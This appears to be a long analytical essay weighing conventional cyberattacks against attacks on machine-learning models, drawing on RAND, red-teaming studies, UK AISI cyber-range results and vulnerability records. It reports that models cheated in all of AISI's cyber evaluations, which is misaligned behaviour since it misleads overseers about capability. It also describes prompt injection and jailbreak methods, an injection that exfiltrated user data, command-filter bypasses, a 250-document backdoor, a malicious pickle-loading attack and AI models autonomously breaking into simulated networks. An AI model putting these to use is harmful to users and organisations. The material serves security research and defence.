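Experienced intruders usually have tools from earlier attacks and colleagues who know how to use them, and they can buy some of what they lack. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to prevent the theft of model parameters (weights), warns against pricing an attack as if the attacker had to develop everything for it. In one example it cites, a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser is estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state agency that already has such a tool pays much less to reuse it, and an attacker who had to buy it could spread the price over 100 targets, at $5,000 each. Some tools are cheap to buy, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

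RAND divides attackers into five tiers by the resources they can put into one operation. OC stands for operational capacity.

| Tier | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
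| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state agency | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise than a syndicate but start with access. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

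RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to estimate how likely an attacker in each tier would be to succeed with each of 38 methods of stealing a model's parameters. It assumed the victim was an average technology company with only widely available protections. It scored the chance of success from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
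|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not yet patched, although a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Making a system run code by means of a prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For theft, these scores support Schneier's argument. An amateur has a 40–60% chance of succeeding with social engineering but at most a 20% chance with extraction. A crime syndicate with a million dollars has no better chance with extraction than the amateur.

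The table probably exaggerates the gap, though. RAND counts a method as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the parameters, so tricking an employee can count even when several steps remain, whereas successful extraction produces a copy. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, given its cost and risk, so the preference they might seem to demonstrate is partly an assumption built into them. RAND adds that most of the experts considered the feasibility of the AI-specific methods highly uncertain.

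The prompt row doesn't fit the general pattern, because the experts thought amateurs more likely to get code to run through a prompt than to find and exploit an unknown flaw. Running code through a prompt is normally a combined attack, since the model has to produce what the attacker wants and the surrounding software has to execute it. RAND left out poisoning and other kinds of prompt injection because they are less likely to be involved in stealing parameters, and its list of attack methods doesn't include evasion. Its scores therefore can't show which route an attacker with a different goal would choose.

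Attackers can also be skilled at ML-specific attacks. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of research on attacks against learned models, Biggio and Roli warn that machine learning "can be the weakest link in the security chain". They describe a long arms race over spam. Filters learned to recognise spam text, so spammers moved their messages into images. Defenders then trained classifiers on the images, and spammers developed new tricks. A spammer with this experience knows far more about getting past filters than about breaking into servers.

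The thief's choice can also depend on the thief's background. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the thieves are machine-learning engineers who have never broken into a network. A break-in might cost them $30,000 and have a 2% chance of success, for an expected loss of $28,000. Extracting the copy worth $30,000 might cost them $8,000 and have an 80% chance of success, for an expected gain of $16,000. Attackers may well use the skills they have, but this favours conventional attacks only to the extent that those skills are conventional.

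### How little research has measured the cost

The numbers in these examples are invented partly because researchers have published few real ones. Apruzzese and colleagues went through all 1,549 papers that the four leading academic security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and those three counted only expenses, not human effort.

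Papers on attacks usually count queries rather than estimate the full cost. A query count leaves out the time someone spends understanding the target and preparing the attack. In an anti-phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, the team that needed the fewest queries was the last to submit. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that researchers estimate the cost of both attacks and defences, including people's time. Until someone does this for a range of attacks, nobody can show by calculation that conventional routes are generally cheaper.

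The title of their paper makes a narrower claim than Schneier's. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no real incident that involved gradients. They admit that they "cannot prove it (yet)", since such attacks may have happened without being found. Criminals may still be attacking models even if none has computed a gradient. The paper's abstract describes attackers who use "simple tactics to subvert ML-driven systems", as in its phishing and spam cases. Someone who gets past a learned filter by guesswork exploits an ML-specific vulnerability, just as someone who computes gradients does.

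*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) covers models that detect intrusions in network traffic. Real attackers can't see such a model's gradients, and its owner doesn't let outsiders query it. The paper repeats the finding of Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of gradients being used in a real intrusion, and describes simple changes to traffic, made without knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack. This supports the view that attackers prefer simple methods, but it doesn't show that they leave the model alone, because those changes are still meant to evade it.

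### When the model is the easier target

Prompt injection is the clearest problem for Schneier's argument. His examples from 2020 are mainly image classifiers and attacks that reconstruct a model or its training data, which all take some technical skill, while injecting a prompt takes almost none. Each attempt also costs so little that it can be profitable even if it rarely works. In an invented example, an injected email costs $1 to prepare and send, succeeds once in 1,000 times, and brings in $5,000 when it does, for an average profit of $4 per email. Phishers also have relevant practice, since they already write messages that persuade the recipient to act.

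A defender of Schneier could reply that the payoff comes from the surrounding software. If the company restricts the assistant's tools so that a successful injection yields only $500, the attacker in this example loses an average of 50 cents per email. But this reply is mostly about how to defend the system, and the attacker has still entered through the model without the skills that a conventional break-in requires.

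For other attackers, the goal is the model's mistake itself. A spammer wants the filter to deliver a message, and a fraudster wants a payment system to approve a transaction. The spammer could also break in and alter the filter, but that would require a second attack, which is usually harder.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes a case in China in which criminals stole people's photographs and used deepfakes, artificially generated video, to pass a government tax office's facial recognition. They then issued fraudulent invoices in those people's names and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think the office could largely have prevented the fraud without a better model, for example by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys.

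### Whether most companies need a model that resists attack

Raff and colleagues look at the problem from the defender's side. They call a model robust if an outsider can't reliably force it to behave the way the outsider wants. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs. In the 2025 version of their paper, they argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for a robust model.

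They support this with a simple comparison. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on anything else, and that all errors are equally costly. If training costs are ignored, the two models do equally well when

loss of accuracy = accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

For example, suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate on normal inputs, and 1% of its inputs are attacks, which all succeed. Out of 10,000 inputs, it gets 495 of the 9,900 normal ones and all 100 attacks wrong, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate across all the inputs to make no more errors than that. Robustness often lowers accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the ordinary model frequently makes fewer errors.

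Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal costs matters a great deal. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the ordinary model's errors in the example cost as much as 1,495 ordinary errors. A robust model is then worth having even if its accuracy is only about 86.3%.

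Raff and colleagues also give examples in which attackers have an easier route. Someone who wanted to change a patient's diagnosis could manipulate a scan so that a model misreads it, but editing the medical record would be much less work. Criminals who target hospitals mainly use ransomware, which locks the victim's files until someone pays, because fooling a hospital's models would take more effort and earn less. Raff and colleagues also doubt that extraction, or copying a model, is worthwhile. Copying a translation service that covers more than 100 languages would mean repeating the attack for over 5,000 language pairs, which would be about as much work as building a translator.

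The 2023 version of Raff and colleagues' paper rates poisoning as unrealistic in most cases, with a probability close to zero. Souly and colleagues later planted a backdoor using 250 documents. Although the backdoor was simple, it makes that rating hard to defend for language models trained on web text. Raff and colleagues' case studies are also a selective sample. They took most of them from a public collection of attacks and left out any that relied on human effort alone, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce racist tweets. This would also exclude prompt injections written by hand, so the survey can't show that such easy attacks are rare.

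They do recommend robust models for some organisations, including governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also include antivirus companies, which sell their detectors to the public, so an attacker can take one apart at home. They expect the balance to shift for everyone else. If a company improves only its standard security and its models' accuracy, they write, attacking the model "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". The example of the thief and the newly secured servers illustrates the same shift.

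### A recent claim about what attackers prefer

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to report security incidents that involve agents, states Schneier's conclusion as an established fact. According to the paper, studies have shown that attackers "overwhelmingly prefer" cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers, to sophisticated attacks optimised against a particular model. Readers might mistake this for a new finding because the paper drew on input from 23 experts.

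The paper by Pustozerova and colleagues is not independent support for the claim that attackers will use conventional weaknesses first. For this claim, they cite only the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Grosse and colleagues. Their own chart counts incidents over time, including those that involve agents and those with a security tag or an official vulnerability number, but it doesn't compare how often attackers used each kind of weakness. The experts contributed views on what an incident report should contain. Anyone who cites the paper alongside Apruzzese and colleagues is therefore counting some of the same evidence twice.

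The comparison also leaves out attacks on the model that take little effort. An attacker can write an injected email in plain English without optimising it against a particular model, and such an email isn't phishing in the usual sense. Pustozerova and colleagues themselves begin by reporting that attackers increasingly target agents through prompt injection and by tampering with the agents' stored memory.

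## Experiments on how much skill each kind of attack takes

Experiments can measure some of the effort and knowledge an attack requires, which most research papers leave out. Testers who attack a system under known conditions can record how many attempts the attack took, how long it lasted and what they had to know. The results don't show which attack a criminal would choose, because testers have permission, usually work on a target that someone else picked, and don't need to make money from a successful attack.

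### An anti-phishing contest in 2021

In the 2021 anti-phishing challenge of MLSEC, a machine-learning security contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector. They could query the detector but not look inside it, and they aimed to use as few queries as possible.

The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit. Apruzzese and colleagues compared it with the third-placed team, which used 608 queries but submitted first. The winner's attack may have cost more overall if the team spent the extra time preparing it. If a query cost one cent and an hour of skilled work cost $50 (both invented prices), saving 288 queries would be worth $2.88, or about three and a half minutes of work. The order of submission is only a rough guide to effort, though, since a team might submit late because it started late.

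Both teams relied only on their expertise in phishing and web pages. The contest is good evidence that people can fool a phishing detector without computing gradients, but it doesn't show that novices can.

### Getting malware past Gmail

Gradients are more useful when the attacker has a copy of the model. With Gmail's permission, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked the software that checks Gmail attachments for malware. Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, a trained model called Magika helps identify the file type so that Gmail can send the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that doesn't check for PDF malware.

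Google had published Magika, and at the time Gmail used the same parameters as the public copy, so the researchers could calculate gradients on their own computers. Other researchers often assume that an attacker knows this much, with less justification. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reports tests of about 2,200 configurations of an intrusion detector, all against an attacker who knows everything about the model, and acknowledges that such knowledge is highly unrealistic for an internal system.

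Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers tested it on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types it recognised. When they could change any byte, five changes were enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files. Some of these changes would stop a file from opening, so they ran a second test on seven common formats, changing only bytes that the file can work without. In that test they needed 13 changes to reach 90%, and with no limit on changes they always succeeded.

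They adapted a published method for choosing the changes. They also had to understand each file format thoroughly to know which bytes they could safely alter, although a public tool helped them find these. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues point out that writing malware and fooling a model often take different expertise, so a malware author might have to learn a new skill or find a partner.

Fooling Magika was also not enough to get malware through Gmail. Gmail appeared to send any file with a .pdf extension to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it, so the researchers had to remove the extension and get past other conventional checks. Gmail then delivered one malicious PDF to a second account they controlled. The file opened normally on a version of Linux, but might not open on other systems without an extension. This single delivery shows that the complete attack was possible, but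 the 90% figure applies only to Magika.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues present a gradient attack as a sensible choice here because the usual way to hide malware from a scanner is laborious. They may be right, but they measured the attack by the number of bytes changed, which they acknowledge doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort. Nobody reads the bytes of an attachment, so a malware author has little reason to keep the number of changes small.

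#### The defence that Gmail adopted

The researchers first tried using a retrained model in Gmail, so that its parameters no longer matched the public copy. When they prepared an attack on one retrained model by changing ten bytes, it worked on another only 35% of the time. But an attacker could recover most of the lost success by training many substitute models and preparing a file that fooled all of them. Training Magika on examples of the attack also helped, but it lowered accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% for changes of up to 15.

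The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model processes them, using one round of AES encryption. An attacker without the key can't reproduce the scrambling, so substitute models are much less useful. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues report that even a well-resourced attacker then has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

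But the defence depends on secrecy. The researchers concede that someone with full access to the system could still succeed, and an intruder might gain that access through a conventional break-in. Gmail has made this model hard enough to fool that the software around it may become the easier target, which is roughly what Schneier expected defenders to do.

### Automated attacks and human testers against published defences

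Defenders of language models have had less success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Some aim to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. The defences add instructions to the prompt, train the model further, filter text with a second model, or hide a check from the attacker.

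Most of the original papers on these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they typically tested against a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that try to keep the model focused on the user's request, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a standard set of attacks to more than 95%. One filter limited the rate to 71%. Another defence runs the model twice and compares its actions. Attackers who didn't know how it worked succeeded 76% of the time, and those with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time.

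The team used a gradient attack against only one defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time. They consider such methods unreliable for language models, because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. Most of their automated attacks instead used a language model to write a candidate text and improve it based on the target's response. In one version, the attacking model also received the part of the original paper that explained the defence.

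They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which people wrote injections for an agent to read. The contestants beat every challenge. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in 100% and the automated search in 69%, though one success among hundreds of people was enough to count. The contestants didn't know which defence they faced, if any, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use after each attempt, whereas someone who emails an injection to a company may see nothing.

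By contrast, simple gradient algorithms were far better than any person at finding inputs that mislead image classifiers. Attacking a language model seems to take less mathematics and more inventive writing, which is a more common skill.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail against an attacker assumed to have a great deal of computing power. They didn't measure how much skill or effort an attacker needs, so their 90% is not the chance that a criminal's one-dollar email succeeds. They think filters remain useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks.

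### What Microsoft's testers found in 100 products

Microsoft employs a team to attack its own products before outsiders do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations, which covered over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The team tested both bare models and complete applications, looking for harmful output or for security breaches such as stolen data.

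In experiments, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient methods require a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. In one test, a model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions were written on a picture.

In another operation, a combined attack, the testers used hand-written injections to find out which internal functions an application had and to make it produce a script that called them. They then ran the script, which sent out users' private data. The attack required no mathematics, but the testers had to understand how the parts of the application fitted together, as a conventional intruder would.

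In another case, an AI application for processing video had a conventional vulnerability because it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. That version allowed server-side request forgery, a well-known type of flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. An attacker who uploaded a crafted video could potentially reach internal resources and gain further privileges. The application's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

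Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that testers should look for both kinds of weakness and start with simple methods, since real attackers are more likely to try those. The cases support this advice but don't show which kind of attack is easier overall. Microsoft chose them to illustrate lessons, and its statistics group operations by the type of harm testers looked for. An injected prompt and an outdated program can both cause a security breach, so those statistics don't distinguish the two kinds of weakness. The testers who found the simple techniques were professionals, and choosing the right one may take expertise.

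### Network attacks carried out by AI models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far a model can get in a conventional attack without human help. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. These ranges imitate ordinary company networks and don't include a trained model as a target. They are still relevant to machine-learning systems, because a company that runs its own model has to keep it on a network with the same kinds of weakness.

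In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described a range called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a small company network. AISI estimated that this would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It began with access to the network, which nobody was defending. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model also completed a second range, Cooling Tower.

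AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12.

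| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

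In each run on Zero Energy, the model started with a connection to the network but no login, and it succeeded if it recovered a protected form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the models only the objective, and that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines about a five-hour break-in refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

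Models improved quickly. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved the best result on The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which its successor then solved reliably. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That estimate is uncertain because only six of the tasks behind it would take an expert eight hours or more.

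#### How far the results apply to real networks

Zero Energy was easier than a real network in several ways. Its machines had automatic protection, but there were no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. Help Net Security notes that a configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

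In other ways the results may understate the danger. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve them.

Results on real software are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, used 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), far more than the 34 (15%) that GPT-5.6 Sol solved, but still fewer than half.

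Automated tests also need careful checking, because a model can get a high score without carrying out the attack the test was designed to measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Which kind of attack AI assistance makes cheaper

A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168, less than the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur for an entire operation. If an amateur could buy that capability, attacker competence would matter much less for conventional attacks, because the model would supply the knowledge. But AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. An amateur using OpenAI's public version would first have to get it to cooperate, which may require attacking the model itself with a jailbreak. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

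Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are easier to misuse because their developers can't monitor or cut off a user who runs a private copy. AISI found that leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The open-weight models did less well on complete network attacks. The Decoder reports that one of them, GLM-5.2, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, while another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI cautions that the measured gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability.

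AI can also reduce the human effort needed to attack models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used language models to write and improve attacks, which would otherwise have taken a person many attempts. Microsoft's testers use a program called PyRIT, which can use one model to jailbreak another automatically. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. The human contestants did better than the automated search in 2025, but that search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy.

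None of these studies compares the effect of AI assistance on the two kinds of attack. AISI reports the hours and dollars a model needs to compromise a network, whereas Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report success rates for attackers with ample computing power. We therefore can't tell from their figures which kind of attack has become cheaper by a larger factor.

AI assistance may save attackers more time on conventional attacks that used to need an expert than on simple attacks on models. Suppose it cuts the human work for any attack by 90%. An attacker who would have spent 20 hours breaking into a network then saves 18 hours, while one who would have spent ten minutes writing an injected email saves nine minutes. This would make break-ins more attractive relative to simple injections, although the injections would still take less work. For attacks on models that require specialist knowledge,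 such as the one on Magika, the saving could be as large as for a break-in.

To compare the two kinds of attack directly, researchers would give people of similar skill the same goal, such as obtaining one document from a company's assistant, and assign each person to attack either the conventional software or the model. Half of each group would have help from AI. The researchers would record how long everyone worked and how much money they spent, including people who failed.

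## What vulnerability records and practitioner surveys show

Public databases list weaknesses found in real software. The best-known identifier is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which refers to one vulnerability in a particular product. GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, keeps a similar database of security advisories for open-source packages. Entries usually also include a code for the type of mistake, taken from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). An entry shows that a flaw existed, whether or not an attacker ever used it.

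### The flaws on record in AI software

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related products. These were the ten most common types of flaw in those advisories. An advisory can carry more than one code.

| Type of flaw | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 |
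| Unsafe loading of untrusted data (deserialization) | 22 |
| Command injection | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (running a script in a visitor's browser) | 19 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 18 |
| Text-matching rules that certain inputs make extremely slow | 14 |
| Allocating resources without a limit | 12 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 11 |
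| SQL injection | 11 |

All of these types of flaw are long established, and Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. This is unsurprising, because an advisory describes a defect in a package's code. The label for the type of flaw also doesn't show whether a model was involved in the attack. For example, if a program runs code that a language model writes, an attacker may be able to exploit it through prompt injection. The advisory can then carry the same code-injection label as one for a program that runs whatever a visitor enters.

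Shifat and colleagues therefore labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using a list of ten risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Each advisory could have several labels. The most common was supply chain, with 44 advisories, which covers ordinary flaws in third-party components, such as missing authentication, as well as deliberate tampering. Excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power to act, applied to 20 advisories, and prompt injection to 18.

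Of the 18 prompt-injection advisories, 13 also involved excessive agency or a program that used the model's output without checking it, so most look like combined attacks. The poisoning label is a less reliable sign of an ML-specific weakness, because four of the seven advisories that received it concerned unsafe loading of data, which is a conventional flaw.

#### How often an attack has to pass through the model

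Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, applied a stricter test. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components covered by huntr, a site that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. Five researchers read the descriptions, sample attacks and patches to decide whether each attack had to pass through a language model. Only 41 of the vulnerabilities (1.4%) met that test.

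In 20 of the 41 flaws, the surrounding program ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had written. Another seven involved database queries written by the model, and seven involved which tools the model called or what it sent to them. The remaining seven occurred when a program displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. One of the flaws was in Langroid, a framework for building agents. An attacker could get the agent to write a malicious expression, and when the program evaluated it, this could give the attacker control of the machine.

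The Langroid flaw allows a combined attack under the two-question test. Hand-written rules would not have produced the expression, and a program that refused to evaluate it would have stopped the attack. Ma and colleagues count only software vulnerabilities, so their definition excludes a model that merely gives a wrong answer. The 1.4% is therefore weak evidence of how common purely ML-specific weaknesses are.

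The percentage also depends heavily on the set of vulnerabilities used to calculate it. Ma and colleagues judged 2,772 of the 2,888 vulnerabilities to be unrelated to language models, and found that 35% of the other 116 needed the model. They report that only 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities in an earlier dataset (0.9%) needed a model. By contrast, *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) classed 98 of 529 (19%) as specific to language models. Ma and colleagues argue that earlier studies often grouped vulnerabilities by the affected project instead of checking whether the attack needed the model.

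Flaws that depend on the model may be rare in these records, but they tend to be serious. More than half of the 41 had the highest severity rating, a larger share than in any of the comparison groups. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the difference.

#### One agent framework with 470 advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that lets a language model run commands, handle files and exchange messages on a user's computer. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies all 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the system that contained the flaw.

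| Location of the flaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter that decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Link between the model's decisions and its tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container meant to isolate the agent | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plug-ins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
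| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of these flaws are clearly conventional. For example, the connections to messaging services identified trusted users partly by details that users could change. Someone could exploit that even if hand-written rules answered the messages instead of a model.

But the shares don't measure relative risk. The command filter was designed on the assumption that a command's text shows what the command does. Researchers bypassed it by, for example, splitting a command across lines or abbreviating its options. Suwansathit and colleagues trace a large family of separate bypasses to that one assumption. A model's readiness to follow instructions in a message is also a single weakness with endless variations, but a new wording of an injected prompt would not normally get a new advisory. In one attack, a malicious skill (a file of instructions that extends what the agent can do)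 got the agent to install malware without going through the command filter at all.

#### Older flaws in machine-learning software

Records for machine-learning software in general are similar. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, examined 854 code repositories. The most frequent problems were denial of service (making a program unavailable), poor input checking, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. Their separate findings on which models attackers target need more caution, because they used a language model to extract threats from articles and wrongly list GPT-2, a language model, as a convolutional network, a design used mainly for images.

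A project can also inherit flaws from the packages it depends on. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) looked at language models whose repositories specify the packages they need, and found that 75.8% included at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Denial of service was again the most common type. The 75.8% figure doesn't show how many of the models an attacker could harm, since a project may never use the faulty part of a package.

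### How loading a model file can run code

Unsafe loading ties for second place in the count by Shifat and colleagues, and it shows how an AI product can be vulnerable even when nothing about learning has failed. Programs often save data to a file and rebuild it later. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, which many developers have used to store models.

A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows, one after another, to rebuild the saved data. Some instructions supply values, such as numbers or text. Others look up a function by name or call it with the supplied values. Harmless files need these instructions too. For example, to rebuild a grid of parameters, a file can name the function that creates grids and supply the grid's dimensions and contents.

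An attacker can use the same instructions for something else:

1. The attacker takes a working model file and adds instructions that name Python's function for running operating-system commands. The value supplied to the function is a command that downloads and starts a malicious program.
2. The attacker uploads the file to a public repository under a plausible name.
3. An engineer downloads the file and loads it.
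4. Python looks up the function and calls it. The command runs with the same privileges as the engineer's program.
5. Python goes on to rebuild the parameters, and the model works normally.

The attack succeeds before the model processes any input. A format that can hold only numbers and a description of their arrangement prevents this attack because it has no instruction for calling a function.

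Ma and colleagues give a similar example from Transformers, a widely used library for running language models. A crafted file in the Trax format could run an attacker's code when the library loaded it. The vulnerability has a CVE number and affects an AI product, but the attack works without any output from the model. Ma and colleagues point out that programmers had studied this kind of flaw extensively before language models existed.

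### Why learned weaknesses rarely get an identifier

A CVE entry usually states which versions of a product have the flaw. A company's security software can compare those versions with the ones the company has installed and report which programs need updating. This works for a coding mistake in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library. It works much less well for evasion, because a gradient attack can fool many models that share neither code nor a supplier.

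In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explored what would happen if weaknesses of this kind got CVE numbers. They worked at the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the organisations that may assign the numbers. The centre had already published a note, under its own numbering, on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The note warned that attackers could make such classifiers give wrong answers that the attackers had chosen.

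Spring and colleagues concluded that the CVE rules would allow a number for this weakness. MD5, an algorithm for producing short fingerprints of data, already has a CVE number for a flaw in its design. Under the rules, a weakness gets a single number when there is no secure way to carry out a specification. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so one number would cover every affected system. In a tally of CVEs, a weakness shared by an enormous number of models would therefore count the same as one missing check in one product.

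They also found several practical difficulties:

- **Ownership:** Gradient descent has no owner who could accept responsibility for repairing it.
- **Severity:** On the standard scale, the weakness scored 10.0, the maximum, because somebody might use an affected model to steer a car. Spring and colleagues doubted that this was a reasonable score.
- **Detection:** Security software can't easily tell which training method a product used, and suppliers of proprietary products rarely disclose it.
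- **Response:** A company might learn that its system is vulnerable and have no repair to install.

Several of the authors and their colleagues at the centre thought such problems might fit better as categories of weakness. The CWE list already had a category for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs poorly. A particular trained model is a better candidate for a CVE number, since it is fairly clearly a product. But other developers may adapt the model and release it under new names with the same weakness.

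In the examples from Ma and colleagues' dataset, the CVE numbers for attacks that involve a model identify flaws in the surrounding software, such as a mathematics component of LangChain (a toolkit for building applications on language models) or the part of the model server vLLM that reads the model's requests to use tools. The Langroid entry likewise identifies a flaw in Langroid, not the fact that the language model will write the malicious expression.

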